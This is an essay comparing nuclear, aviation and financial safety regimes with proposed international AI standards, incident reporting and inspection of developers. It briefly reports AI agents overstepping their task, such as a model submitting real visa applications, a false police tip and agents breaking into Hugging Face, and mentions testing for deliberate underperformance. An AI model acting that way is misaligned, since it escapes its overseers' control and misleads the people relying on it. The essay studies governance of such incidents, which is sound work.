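The IAEA's *Safety Standards and Security Guidelines* describes three layers of standards. The top layer, a short document called the Safety Fundamentals, states ten principles, such as that a plant's operator bears the main responsibility for its safety, and one objective, to protect people and the environment from the harmful effects of radiation. The Safety Requirements, in the middle layer, set out what has to happen and use the word "shall". The Safety Guides, by far the largest group, recommend ways of meeting the requirements and use the word "should". A regulator or operator may replace a recommended method with another that works equally well.

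For example, the IAEA requires a national regulator to employ enough qualified people for the number and type of facilities it oversees. The accompanying guide, *GSG-12 Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, gives advice on how to structure, manage and staff the regulator. The requirement doesn't set a fixed number, such as 200 inspectors, so it suits both France, which has more than fifty power reactors, and countries with a single small research reactor.

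IAEA staff and outside experts draft each standard, committees of specialists from member states review it, and governments can then comment. Britain's nuclear regulator collects the country's comments (ONR, *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*). According to IAEA training slides, the 35-country Board of Governors gives final approval to requirements, while the Director General approves guides. Governments therefore decide what is required and leave most of the methods to technical staff.

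Although the standards use the word "shall", they bind countries only in projects that involve the agency. Many countries adopt them anyway, partly because their regulators can use rules that specialists from dozens of countries have already debated.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

When the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to run its power stations safely. Governments negotiated such a treaty between 1992 and 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. They based its duties largely on safety principles that the IAEA had published in 1993, according to the agency's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024).

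The preamble to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) commits countries to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards, and refers them to international guidelines for up-to-date methods. The convention requires each country to have safety laws, a licensing system, inspections and a regulator with enough authority, money and staff. The country must keep that regulator separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy. It must also ensure that operators assess safety before they build a plant and throughout its life, and that they report significant incidents to the regulator.

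Some of these duties are fairly weak. If a country cannot bring an old plant up to standard, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when setting the date. The convention contains no penalties, and countries that disagree about what it means must consult each other at a meeting.

Countries enforce the convention mainly by questioning each other. Every three years, each government writes a national report on how it has carried out its duties. The others send written questions about the report, which the government answers in writing and then in person before a group of countries in Vienna. These discussions are confidential, to encourage frankness. At the April 2026 meeting, other countries commended Switzerland in four areas and identified one challenge, the long-term supply of technical experts, according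 to the Swiss regulator ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026).

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) states that, of the convention's 98 parties, 87 attended the meeting and 13 submitted no report. Governments asked 5,481 written questions, about 64 per report, and left only 79 unanswered. They identified 164 challenges. The *Summary Report* admits that incomplete participation makes the reviews less effective and that different groups of countries used different standards of judgement.

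None of the 13 countries that failed to report has a nuclear power station, which makes their absence less serious. The United States, Russia, China and India all took part, but they might well have stayed out if the convention had included inspectors and fines.

The convention's effect on reactor safety is harder to judge. *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 study by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that most parties that answered its survey thought the convention useful, but those governments were judging a process they ran themselves. Japan belonged to the convention and wrote its reports, yet until after the 2011 Fukushima accident its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Switzerland later proposed amending the convention to include stricter rules on reactor design, but other governments resisted, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

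### What AI standards could contain

An AI version of the Safety Fundamentals could start from a single goal, that people remain able to understand, correct and stop the AI systems they build. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* comes close to this when it says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align them (make them pursue what people intend) and control them. A second principle, taken from nuclear practice, could give the developer the main responsibility for its model's safety. The table suggests how the two lower layers might follow from the goal.

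| Subject | Requirement ("shall") | Guide ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test a covered model for dangerous capabilities before release or wide internal use, and give the regulator the evidence | Which tests to run, how many attempts to allow, how to check whether the model is underperforming on purpose |
| Security of model weights | Protect the weights against the attackers that such a model is likely to attract | Access controls, limits on outgoing data, practice attacks |
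| Incident reporting | Report serious losses of control and near misses, and keep the evidence | Severity levels, log formats, model forms, worked cases |
| AI systems that do AI research | Keep people able to follow the work and stop it | Which steps should trigger human review, how to measure the share of research that AI does |

The guides would need to be revised often, and the requirements much less often. A test may become useless once models score full marks on it, but a duty to test will still make sense. As at the IAEA, governments could vote on the requirements and let the body's technical staff issue the guides. But IAEA documents often take several years to write, and an AI guide that took that long would describe models that were no longer in use.

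### One requirement worked through

Incident reporting shows how the layers fit together, and 2026 had real cases to test them on. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August, the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case and the voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October.

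The top-level principle might be that people should find out when an AI system has escaped their control and learn enough to prevent another escape. This principle names no technology and sets no deadline, so governments could keep it unchanged for decades.

The requirement has to specify which events count. Rules that cover only events causing serious harm miss many incidents. The visa applications harmed nobody, and according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell below the state's reporting threshold. The US agencies chose a better test, defining a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the measures that limit its task or preserve human oversight. An event can qualify even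 if it affects nobody outside the company.

A requirement based on that definition might read: "The developer shall report control incidents and near misses to its national regulator, whether they occur in training, testing, internal use or public use. It shall keep records from which an investigator can reconstruct what the model did." The requirement would clearly cover the visa case. The US agencies define near misses as events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident. Near misses are worth including because they happen more often than accidents and may reveal the same weakness earlier.

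Reporting deadlines are harder to get right. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If the deadline runs from the event, a company can miss it before learning of the incident, but if it runs from discovery, a company that rarely checks its logs gains extra time. The deadline should therefore run from discovery, and developers should also be required to look for incidents.

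The guide should explain how to look for incidents. It could recommend searching agents' logs every day for contact with outside websites, and storing the logs where the agents cannot alter them. It could include the visa case as an example, with a suggested severity level. A company with a better way of finding incidents could use that instead and explain why it works. If the requirement itself named a log format, companies would have to keep using that format until governments voted to change it.

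Reporting also creates a legal risk that technical guides cannot remove. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what engineers knew and when, which helps somebody suing the company as much as somebody trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI, a research organisation, recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that give companies some legal protection when they report early and honestly. Each country would have to write that protection into its own law, but an international requirement could oblige it to do so without prescribing the terms.

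### Material that already exists

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most complete text available. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security contains ten commitments, including ones on risk assessment, protection of model weights and incident reports. A company must make its first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days of a death.

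Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. But the AI Act binds all of them, and a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets its duties in some other way. The Act therefore works rather like the Safety Requirements and the code like a guide, except that the European system has a regulator that can issue fines. GovAI still finds gaps in this system, which does not require incidents to be independently investigated or developers to routinely share the lessons with each other.

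The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, in which national delegations have equal votes. It has published standards on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks. Companies can adopt these standards voluntarily, and governments can make them binding by referring to them in law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the committee works slowly, usually revises a standard every five years, places most of its texts behind a paywall, and has concentrated on AI in general rather than on frontier models.

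That paper proposes giving more of the work to the AI safety institutes, government bodies with staff who can test models. It assigns different tasks to different groups of countries. Like-minded countries could move fastest on safety thresholds, where values and appetite for risk matter most. A group that included both the United States and China would do better to start with incident response plans. A worldwide committee would have the most legitimacy but would be the slowest and, the paper argues, the least expert. A new regulator could use all these arrangements, but its members would have to decide which text prevails when two conflict.

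Somebody also has to check whether a company meets the standards. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts, intends to turn existing standards into detailed criteria that outside assessors can use. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also lists what a good evaluation should disclose, including the tools the model had, the methods testers used to bring out its abilities, and the resources available.

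Details such as the number of attempts allowed can reverse the result of a safety test. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of independent attempts. A tester who allows one attempt has a 98% chance of seeing it fail, while a tester who allows a hundred has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Both could honestly report that they had tested the model, but a regulator told only that it had "passed" would not know how many attempts the test allowed.

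OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, is the most recent of these proposals. The company wants common ways to measure how much AI research is being done by AI systems themselves, standards for human oversight of that research, and a shared system for classifying and reporting incidents. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, that the system would cover incidents in tests as well as in the real world. According to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, OpenAI had released its own framework for reporting misalignment a few days earlier, along with six more incidents.

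Governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, and the standards themselves would not be licences or approval requirements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that OpenAI would run the process through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and build on safety institutes in ten other countries. China is not among them. A Chinese company might still adopt the resulting measurements, but the Chinese government would have had no part in writing them.

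The European code, the American guidance and OpenAI's proposal all cover incident reporting, which makes it the likeliest subject for an early international standard.

### Whether the science is ready

The main objection to writing standards now is that nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel vessel will withstand and add a safety margin, but they have no comparable way to calculate whether an AI agent will stay within its instructions. If a standard sets a pass mark on an unreliable test, companies will train their models to pass, governments will treat the certificate as proof of safety, and researchers with a better idea will have to argue against an official method.

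The objection is right about pass marks, but many useful standards don't need them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes a sensible division in a 2024 plan by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The agency considered terminology, shared testing practices and plans for responding to incidents ready for standards, but thought methods for interpreting what happens inside a model needed more research. Protecting model weights from theft is even easier to standardise, since much of it is ordinary computer security.

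A regulator could therefore begin with requirements about process and evidence, without specifying what score makes a model safe. It can require the developer to state which dangers it looked for, how it looked, what it found and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable, and to let an independent assessor check the work. After a few years, officials could compare those statements with the incidents that followed and learn which tests had predicted trouble. This would give them evidence for setting a pass mark, which they would not collect by waiting for the science to mature.

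The history of nuclear safety standards partly supports this approach. The IAEA's first standards, in 1958, covered the handling of isotopes, which laboratories already knew a good deal about. It did not start its main programme of standards for power reactors until 1974, twenty years after the first power reactor supplied electricity to a grid. By then engineers had plenty of operating experience, but countries had also built many reactors without common standards, including some that were later expensive to improve.

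Process requirements also have a serious weakness, because a developer can complete every step, write an excellent report and still release a dangerous model. These requirements are effective only if someone with enough expertise can review the evidence and block the release until the evidence is convincing. That power would normally belong to a national regulator. If AI is as dangerous as MIRI believes, even a competent regulator might have no evidence good enough to justify a release, and requiring evidence would then amount to a ban. People who oppose a ban but support such a requirement should be prepared for that possibility.

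### Who controls the standards and who enforces them

AI companies know the most about frontier models, so any organization that writes standards will need their help. The companies also want to lead the work. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

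Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the companies' offer but join the drafting alongside civil society, oversee the whole process, and make the resulting standards enforceable. If companies alone choose what the standards cover, they are likely to settle the technical questions that help them sell products everywhere and avoid rules about their own conduct. The paper calls a standard "only a suggestion" if compliance is voluntary.

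Brookings cites two financial bodies as models. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes recommendations against money laundering, and a country on its blacklist finds it much harder to deal with foreign banks. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Neither body's rules are binding in international law, but they work because national authorities and banks attach consequences to breaking them.

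The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers in the United States, is a better precedent for government control than the companies may have intended. It is a private organisation, but firms that deal with the public generally have to join. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body would need the same powers to be more than a trade association with rules, and with them it would meet much of Brookings' demand within the United States.

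The case for enforcement is strongest where safety takes time or money. A company that delays a release for three months of tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even companies that support the standard will be tempted to do less. The case is weaker for technical methods, where a binding rule can force everyone to keep using an inferior test. Brookings would also extend the standards to competition, including other developers' access to computing power. That may be good policy, but it would draw a safety regulator into commercial disputes that have little to do with catastrophic risk and give companies more reasons to oppose the regulator.

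OpenAI wants binding national rules but voluntary international standards. On 9 September, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). According to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), these would include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. Twelve days later, OpenAI insisted that international standards should leave decisions about such requirements to governments. The two positions are compatible, and nuclear regulation also combines them.

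But nuclear countries have also promised each other, through the Convention on Nuclear Safety, to have a law and a regulator. OpenAI's international proposal contains no such promise, so a country could help write the standards and then apply none of them. Altman's July plan to reserve technology for those who follow the rules would put some pressure on importing countries, but none on the United States.

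A short AI convention could supply the missing commitment. It would bind countries to require frontier developers to test their systems, secure them and report incidents, to give a national authority the power to enforce those duties, and to answer questions from other members. The methods for meeting these duties would stay in voluntary guides. Such a convention would ask less of governments than inspections or a ban, and rival powers have already accepted a similar nuclear convention. But if the AI convention copied the nuclear one's licensing requirement, Congress would have to pass a law before the United States could comply, because the present US framework is voluntary.

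## Overseeing national regulators or inspecting companies directly

A convention that obliges countries to regulate their AI companies is worth little unless someone checks whether those countries comply. An international body could send its own staff into the companies to examine models, test results and security, or it could examine each country's regulator and leave that regulator to inspect the companies.

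Suppose a developer in Seoul finishes training a model that the rules cover. Under direct inspection, international staff would read the developer's evidence, run their own tests and say what had to change before release. If the international body oversaw regulators instead, Korean officials would do this work. Foreign reviewers would come every few years to ask whether those officials had the legal power to get the evidence and the skill to understand it, and how they had responded the last time a company's evidence was poor.

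Overseeing national regulators leaves daily decisions to officials close to the company. They speak the language, know the engineers and can get a court order quickly, and a developer that has to fix a dangerous fault overnight has a single office to call. Commercial secrets also stay in the country. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that this matters most for the leading companies, whose training methods would probably leak if an international body scrutinised them.

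Overseeing companies through national regulators works only if those regulators are competent and honest. Officials who lack expertise often know it and welcome advice, but those protecting a favoured company have an incentive to give reviewers a good impression, and reviewers who depend on their cooperation may not notice the favouritism. Japan's nuclear regulator, to some extent, both lacked expertise and protected the industry.

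### What peer review found in Japan, and what it missed

In June 2007 ten senior regulators from nine countries, with IAEA staff, spent six days reviewing the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which oversaw Japan's nuclear power stations. Japan had invited them and chosen what they would cover. They read NISA's self-assessment, interviewed officials and watched an inspection. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) calls such a review "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other.

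The reviewers found some serious gaps. Japanese law allowed inspections only at set times, and any further access could depend on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The reviewers recommended giving inspectors the authority to inspect at any time. They also noted that Japan had no legal requirements for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand, because it considered the plants safe enough already. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily. On this point, the reviewers suggested only that NISA "continue to develop" its approach.

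The IAEA reviewers were even milder about independence. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but they judged it "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and suggested that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident, The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) credited the IAEA with calling for regulatory independence in 2007, which overstated what the reviewers had written.

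On 11 March 2011 a tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The four worst-affected reactors stood 10 metres above sea level, and equipment for removing their heat stood at 4 metres. IAEA experts who visited soon afterwards found that the plant's licence still assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The operator, TEPCO, had raised its own estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002, but the national regulator, NISA, had never reviewed the new figure or the protection TEPCO added in response. The experts concluded that Japan had lacked an effective regulatory framework for tsunami safety.

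Two Japanese inquiries published their final reports in July 2012. The government's investigation committee, in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, found that NISA knew it should revise national rules with reference to IAEA standards but had mostly failed to do so. For example, officials began revising the emergency guide in 2006 and discussed the IAEA's idea of a zone close to each plant for early protective action, but left the zone out after talks between NISA and the commission responsible for the guide. The committee also found that NISA had too few staff for much contact with foreign regulators.

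Parliament's commission was harsher. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, it called NISA's relationship with TEPCO "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. NISA had asked for new earthquake safety checks by 2009. TEPCO privately put off finishing them until 2016, and by March 2011 it had done none of the resulting work on reactors 1 to 3. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reported that the commission thought the accident "may have been preventable" if NISA had copied requirements the American regulator introduced after the attacks of September 2001.

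The 2007 reviewers had formed almost the opposite impression of NISA. They thought it tended to overrule operators instead of listening to them, and encouraged it to build more trust with the industry. Reviewers are unlikely to discover regulatory capture through six days of interviews with helpful officials, especially when those officials wrote the main briefing.

The reviewers also could not make Japan act on the problems they did see. Before the accident, Japan had not invited the IAEA back to check on progress. Claims Journal (2016) reported that Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said in 2016 that his country had never acted on the 2007 finding about inspections. A second IAEA team had just reviewed the regulator that replaced NISA in 2012. According to the IAEA (2016), the team found the new body independent and transparent but short of technical competence, and it again raised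 the issue of inspectors' access. Japan changed the law in 2017 and began its new inspections in 2020, nearly thirteen years after the first recommendation.

Peer review identified a weakness, and might have made the plants safer if Japan had acted on it. But peer review depends on the government being willing to listen, and a government that protects an industry is the least likely to do so.

### Aviation audits and the power to shut out flights

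Civil aviation has a stronger version of the same arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards, while national authorities license pilots, certify aircraft and inspect airlines. Under ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), auditors assess how effectively a country oversees safety, looking at whether it has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and a way to get problems fixed.

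The audits are compulsory. In the cycle that ended in 2010, every member country had to host at least one, and ICAO carried out about 40 a year. It has since moved to continuous monitoring, which lets it focus on the countries with the greatest risks. Auditors also return to check on changes. Nigeria, for example, scored 70.12% in 2023, and in April 2026 an ICAO team went back to check whether it had made the corrections it had promised, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). If auditors find that a country cannot properly oversee its airlines or airports, they can declare a "significant safety concern".

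Overseeing national regulators takes few people. ICAO (2025) lists 27 auditors for the airworthiness of aircraft and 14 for accident investigation, and some may cover more than one subject. An organisation that inspected every airline itself would need thousands of inspectors.

Countries may still depart from the standards. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, a government that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. This makes it easier for governments to join, because they do not have to accept every rule, and it alerts other countries to the differences. An AI agreement could copy this article almost word for word. A country that tested models before public release but not before companies used them internally would have to report that, and other governments could take it into account.

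ICAO cannot stop an airline from flying, but its member states can. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and Trager and colleagues explain that if an authority fails, the FAA can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. Since the FAA judges the authority and not the individual airline, a well-run airline can lose its American routes because its government regulates badly. That gives the airline a strong reason to demand a better regulator at home, whereas NISA's weakness caused TEPCO no losses abroad.

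Importing countries can also ban a product that the most powerful regulator still allows. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed a day later. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft after delegating many of the checks to Boeing, did not ground it until 13 March. China and the EU controlled their own airspace, so they could act without inspecting Boeing's factory or getting American permission.

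### Direct supervision in the European Union

National authorities enforce much of the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission has exclusive responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models and supervises their developers directly through its AI Office. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, the country where a company has its European headquarters usually takes the lead. This has left Ireland responsible for many of the largest American technology companies and led other countries to complain of delay. Central supervision avoids this reliance on one country's regulator, and it means that 27 governments don't each have to recruit from the same few specialists.

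Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand a developer's technical documentation and the results of its safety tests. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model, which can include its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a dangerous model.

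After an evaluation, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine a developer for refusing access or for breaking the underlying rules. These powers go well beyond those the IAEA or ICAO has over companies. But developers do not need the office's approval to release a model, so the office is not a licensing authority. Developers of models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

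The EU could create such powers because its members already share a parliament, a body of law and a court that can overturn the Commission's decisions. The Commission also has decades of experience investigating companies under competition law. A worldwide AI body would have none of this, and China and the United States would be unlikely to accept a common court that could order their companies to hand over source code.

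The EU's leverage over American developers is easier to reproduce. The developers comply because they want to sell to the EU's population of about 450 million, not because the US government has agreed to European inspection. Other large markets, or groups of smaller ones, could also make compliance a condition of selling there without waiting for a treaty.

### A plan to certify countries

Trager and colleagues would combine audits like ICAO's with this kind of market pressure. The group, mostly academics but including two Microsoft employees, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies.

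Under the plan, countries with leading AI companies would first set up national regulators, help other countries do the same, and agree on minimum standards. One version would require each country to license models trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

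The organization would then examine each country's laws and its ability to enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips and models. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* suggests that a few major countries could begin, and that the prospect of losing trade would encourage others to join.

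In a stricter version, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. Governments often avoid punishing a rule-breaker because it is costly and they hope someone else will do it. If the bans were already law, a government would need to make a special effort not to enforce them. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others that found treaties with a trade component much more likely to achieve their aims, but admit that the stricter version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

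The organization would inspect companies directly only if their government asked, and that government would still impose any penalties. Direct inspection would suit small countries that could not afford a specialised regulator, and it would make their claims more convincing to others. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared its inspections to a lift company's, since people might trust a notice less if it said the building's owner had inspected the lift.

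An import ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Officials can check a plane when it lands, but they cannot tell which model helped to write the software in an imported car, and people can use a foreign model online without importing anything physical. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is difficult to control. Restricting chips is more practical, but it would work only if the countries that supply them took part.

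The country that hosts the leading companies poses a bigger problem. In 2023 Trager and colleagues presumed that such countries would regulate their own companies, and thought licensing laws were likely within a few years. The United States has passed no such law, so it would fail the standards they described. Other countries would then have to give up American AI, on which many of their businesses depend, or certify the United States even though it did not qualify. They also could not put much pressure on the United States by withholding chips, because American companies design most of them.

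Something similar has happened in finance. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force gave US rules on disclosing who really owns companies its lowest rating. It did not blacklist the country, and foreign banks kept dealing with American ones. A small country with the same overall record might not have been listed either, but nobody could seriously have threatened to cut off the world's largest financial centre.

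Secrecy makes certifying the host country harder still. Suppose an American company discovers how to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. The organization would need to know about this to set a sensible compute threshold, but the American government might fear that sharing the discovery would help China. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's methods for handling national intelligence, such as private briefings for the director general and a few trusted staff. The organization could also adopt a standard that a country recommended without fully explaining why. Trager and colleagues concede that governments would still withhold some information, so the organization would know least about the companies with the most dangerous models.

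### The national bodies that reviewers would find

Many countries currently have no regulator with power over frontier models for an international body to review. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had set up AI safety institutes by August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. These institutes have much of the expertise a regulator would need, but most were not given regulatory powers.

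| Jurisdiction | Main body for advanced models | How it gets access | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | Legal demand | Yes, within the EU |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with other agencies | Voluntary arrangements | CAISI cannot; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Agreement with developers | No |
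| China | Cyberspace Administration | Compulsory registration of public services | Yes, mainly on grounds of content |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | Legal demand | It can order corrections |

Britain's institute is among the best at testing frontier models, but developers have no legal duty to cooperate with it. China's Cyberspace Administration can block a chatbot's public release, but its assessments have focused more on what the chatbot says, including about politics, than on loss of control. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides proper legal powers, but its maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000) is negligible for a frontier developer.

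American arrangements are the most important and the hardest to assess. Access before release is voluntary under the executive order of 2 June 2026, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in *Lawfare*, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. A reviewer would find that officials have real power over companies but no licensing law specifying when they should use it.

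Authority over AI in the United States is also divided between the federal government and the states. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework that would draw on frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal institution. Until Congress creates such a framework, an international reviewer would have to consult several state governments to learn how the country regulates AI, and the federal government could not easily promise that those states would fix any problems the reviewer found.

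An international regulator would mostly be unable to see military AI. A country could pass a review of its civilian regulator while its army trained a more dangerous model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and that governments frequently do not publish their rules for these uses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a country has secret rules or none. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their plan because they expect agreement on it to take longer.

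### When direct inspection is needed

For routine safety work, overseeing national regulators is better than inspecting companies directly. If international staff approved each model's tests, companies would have to satisfy two authorities that might give conflicting orders, and national officials could blame the international body for anything it missed. Direct inspection makes sense where a national regulator cannot do the job or where other countries have good reason not to trust it.

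Direct international inspection is most clearly needed when a government may itself want to break a treaty limit. If countries agree to cap training runs, the United States and China will not accept assurances from each other's regulators, however competent the officials are. International inspectors would have to check the chips and computation themselves, but they would not need to examine how the company manages its staff or answers its customers. Direct inspection is also needed when a government owns the developer or depends on it for military work, because the national regulator would be inspecting its own employer's project.

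A country may also host a frontier developer without having a capable regulator. A small country in this position can ask for international inspectors, as Trager and colleagues propose. The United States probably wouldn't ask, so other countries' best option would be to make inspection a condition of selling to their citizens. The EU already does this, but its inspectors can protect people elsewhere only if the developer changes the model everywhere.

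An agreement should also cover cases where a national regulator ignores its reviewers. It could allow international inspectors into a company if the regulator left a serious finding unresolved for six months or concealed a dangerous incident. Governments would find this easier to accept than permanent inspection, since they could avoid the inspections by fixing the problem. The deadline has to be short. Less than four years passed between the Japanese review and the Fukushima accident, and AI developers can replace their models several times in that period.

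Reviewers could find more of these failures if they repeated some of the regulator's work instead of relying on interviews. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If national regulators had badly mishandled 3 of those 15 cases, and international specialists re-examined 5 at random with access to the models and the original evidence, the specialists would have a 74% chance of picking at least one of the 3. This would take a third of the work of inspecting every model, and the regulators would not know in advance which decisions they would have to defend. The specialists would still need access to the companies for those five cases, so a government that wanted to keep all foreign inspectors out would have to accept a weaker check on its regulator.

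## Writing rules that keep the regulator out of minor operational detail

A government that lets international inspectors into its companies will want to limit what those inspectors can demand. In nuclear law, agreements between the IAEA and its member states restrict what inspectors may ask for and how long they may spend on site, and national safety rules restrict what a regulator may require of a plant that already has a licence. Many of these limits are numerical, which makes them more useful than a general promise to be reasonable.

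### What safeguards inspectors may not do

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, sets the standard terms for inspecting countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, two such countries with growing nuclear industries, pressed for limits on inspections during the negotiations because their competitors in nuclear-armed states would not have to admit inspectors. AI companies would make the same complaint about any inspection that their foreign rivals escaped.

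Paragraph 4 requires the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development or causing "undue interference" in its peaceful nuclear activities, particularly in how operators run their plants. Under paragraph 6, the agency should concentrate its checks on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material that could readily be made into a weapon, and keep checks on other material to a minimum, as long as this doesn't stop safeguards from working.

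Other paragraphs turn these aims into rules for inspectors. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and if a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study it on the government's premises. Once the two sides have agreed on "strategic points" in a plant, inspectors on routine inspections may visit only those points and examine the records. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so if they want a container moved, they have to ask the operator to do it.

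The agreement doesn't define "undue", so paragraph 4 alone would settle few arguments. The exemptions and the cap on inspections are more useful because they give figures.

The IAEA compares nuclear materials using the effective kilogram, a unit that reflects how useful a material is for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne at 90% counts as 810 effective kilograms and a tonne of reactor fuel at 4% counts as 1.6. Natural uranium counts for a ten-thousandth of its weight.

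If a government asks, the agency must exempt gram quantities of material used in instrument sensors. A government can also exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium (with an adjustment for enrichment), 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Despite their tonnage, the natural uranium and thorium allowances each equal one effective kilogram.

These allowances are national totals, so owners can't avoid inspection by dividing a large stock among many small users. Safeguards apply again if somebody wants to process or store exempt material together with inspected material. An AI treaty that exempted small groups of chips could also limit the total number exempted in each country, which would make it harder for a developer to split a large training run across exempt sites.

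### The cap on routine inspections

The agreement limits the time inspectors may spend at each kind of site. A person-day means one inspector on site for up to eight hours, and a person-year is 300 of those days. For large plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* gives this formula:

maximum person-days a year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's stock or its yearly throughput, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. A plant with 400 effective kilograms can receive up to 600 person-days of routine inspection a year, enough for two inspectors on each of 300 days. A plant with 1,600 effective kilograms can receive up to 1,200 person-days.

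| Site | Most routine inspection allowed in a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection | A laboratory with 2 kilograms of plutonium |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days | A power reactor |
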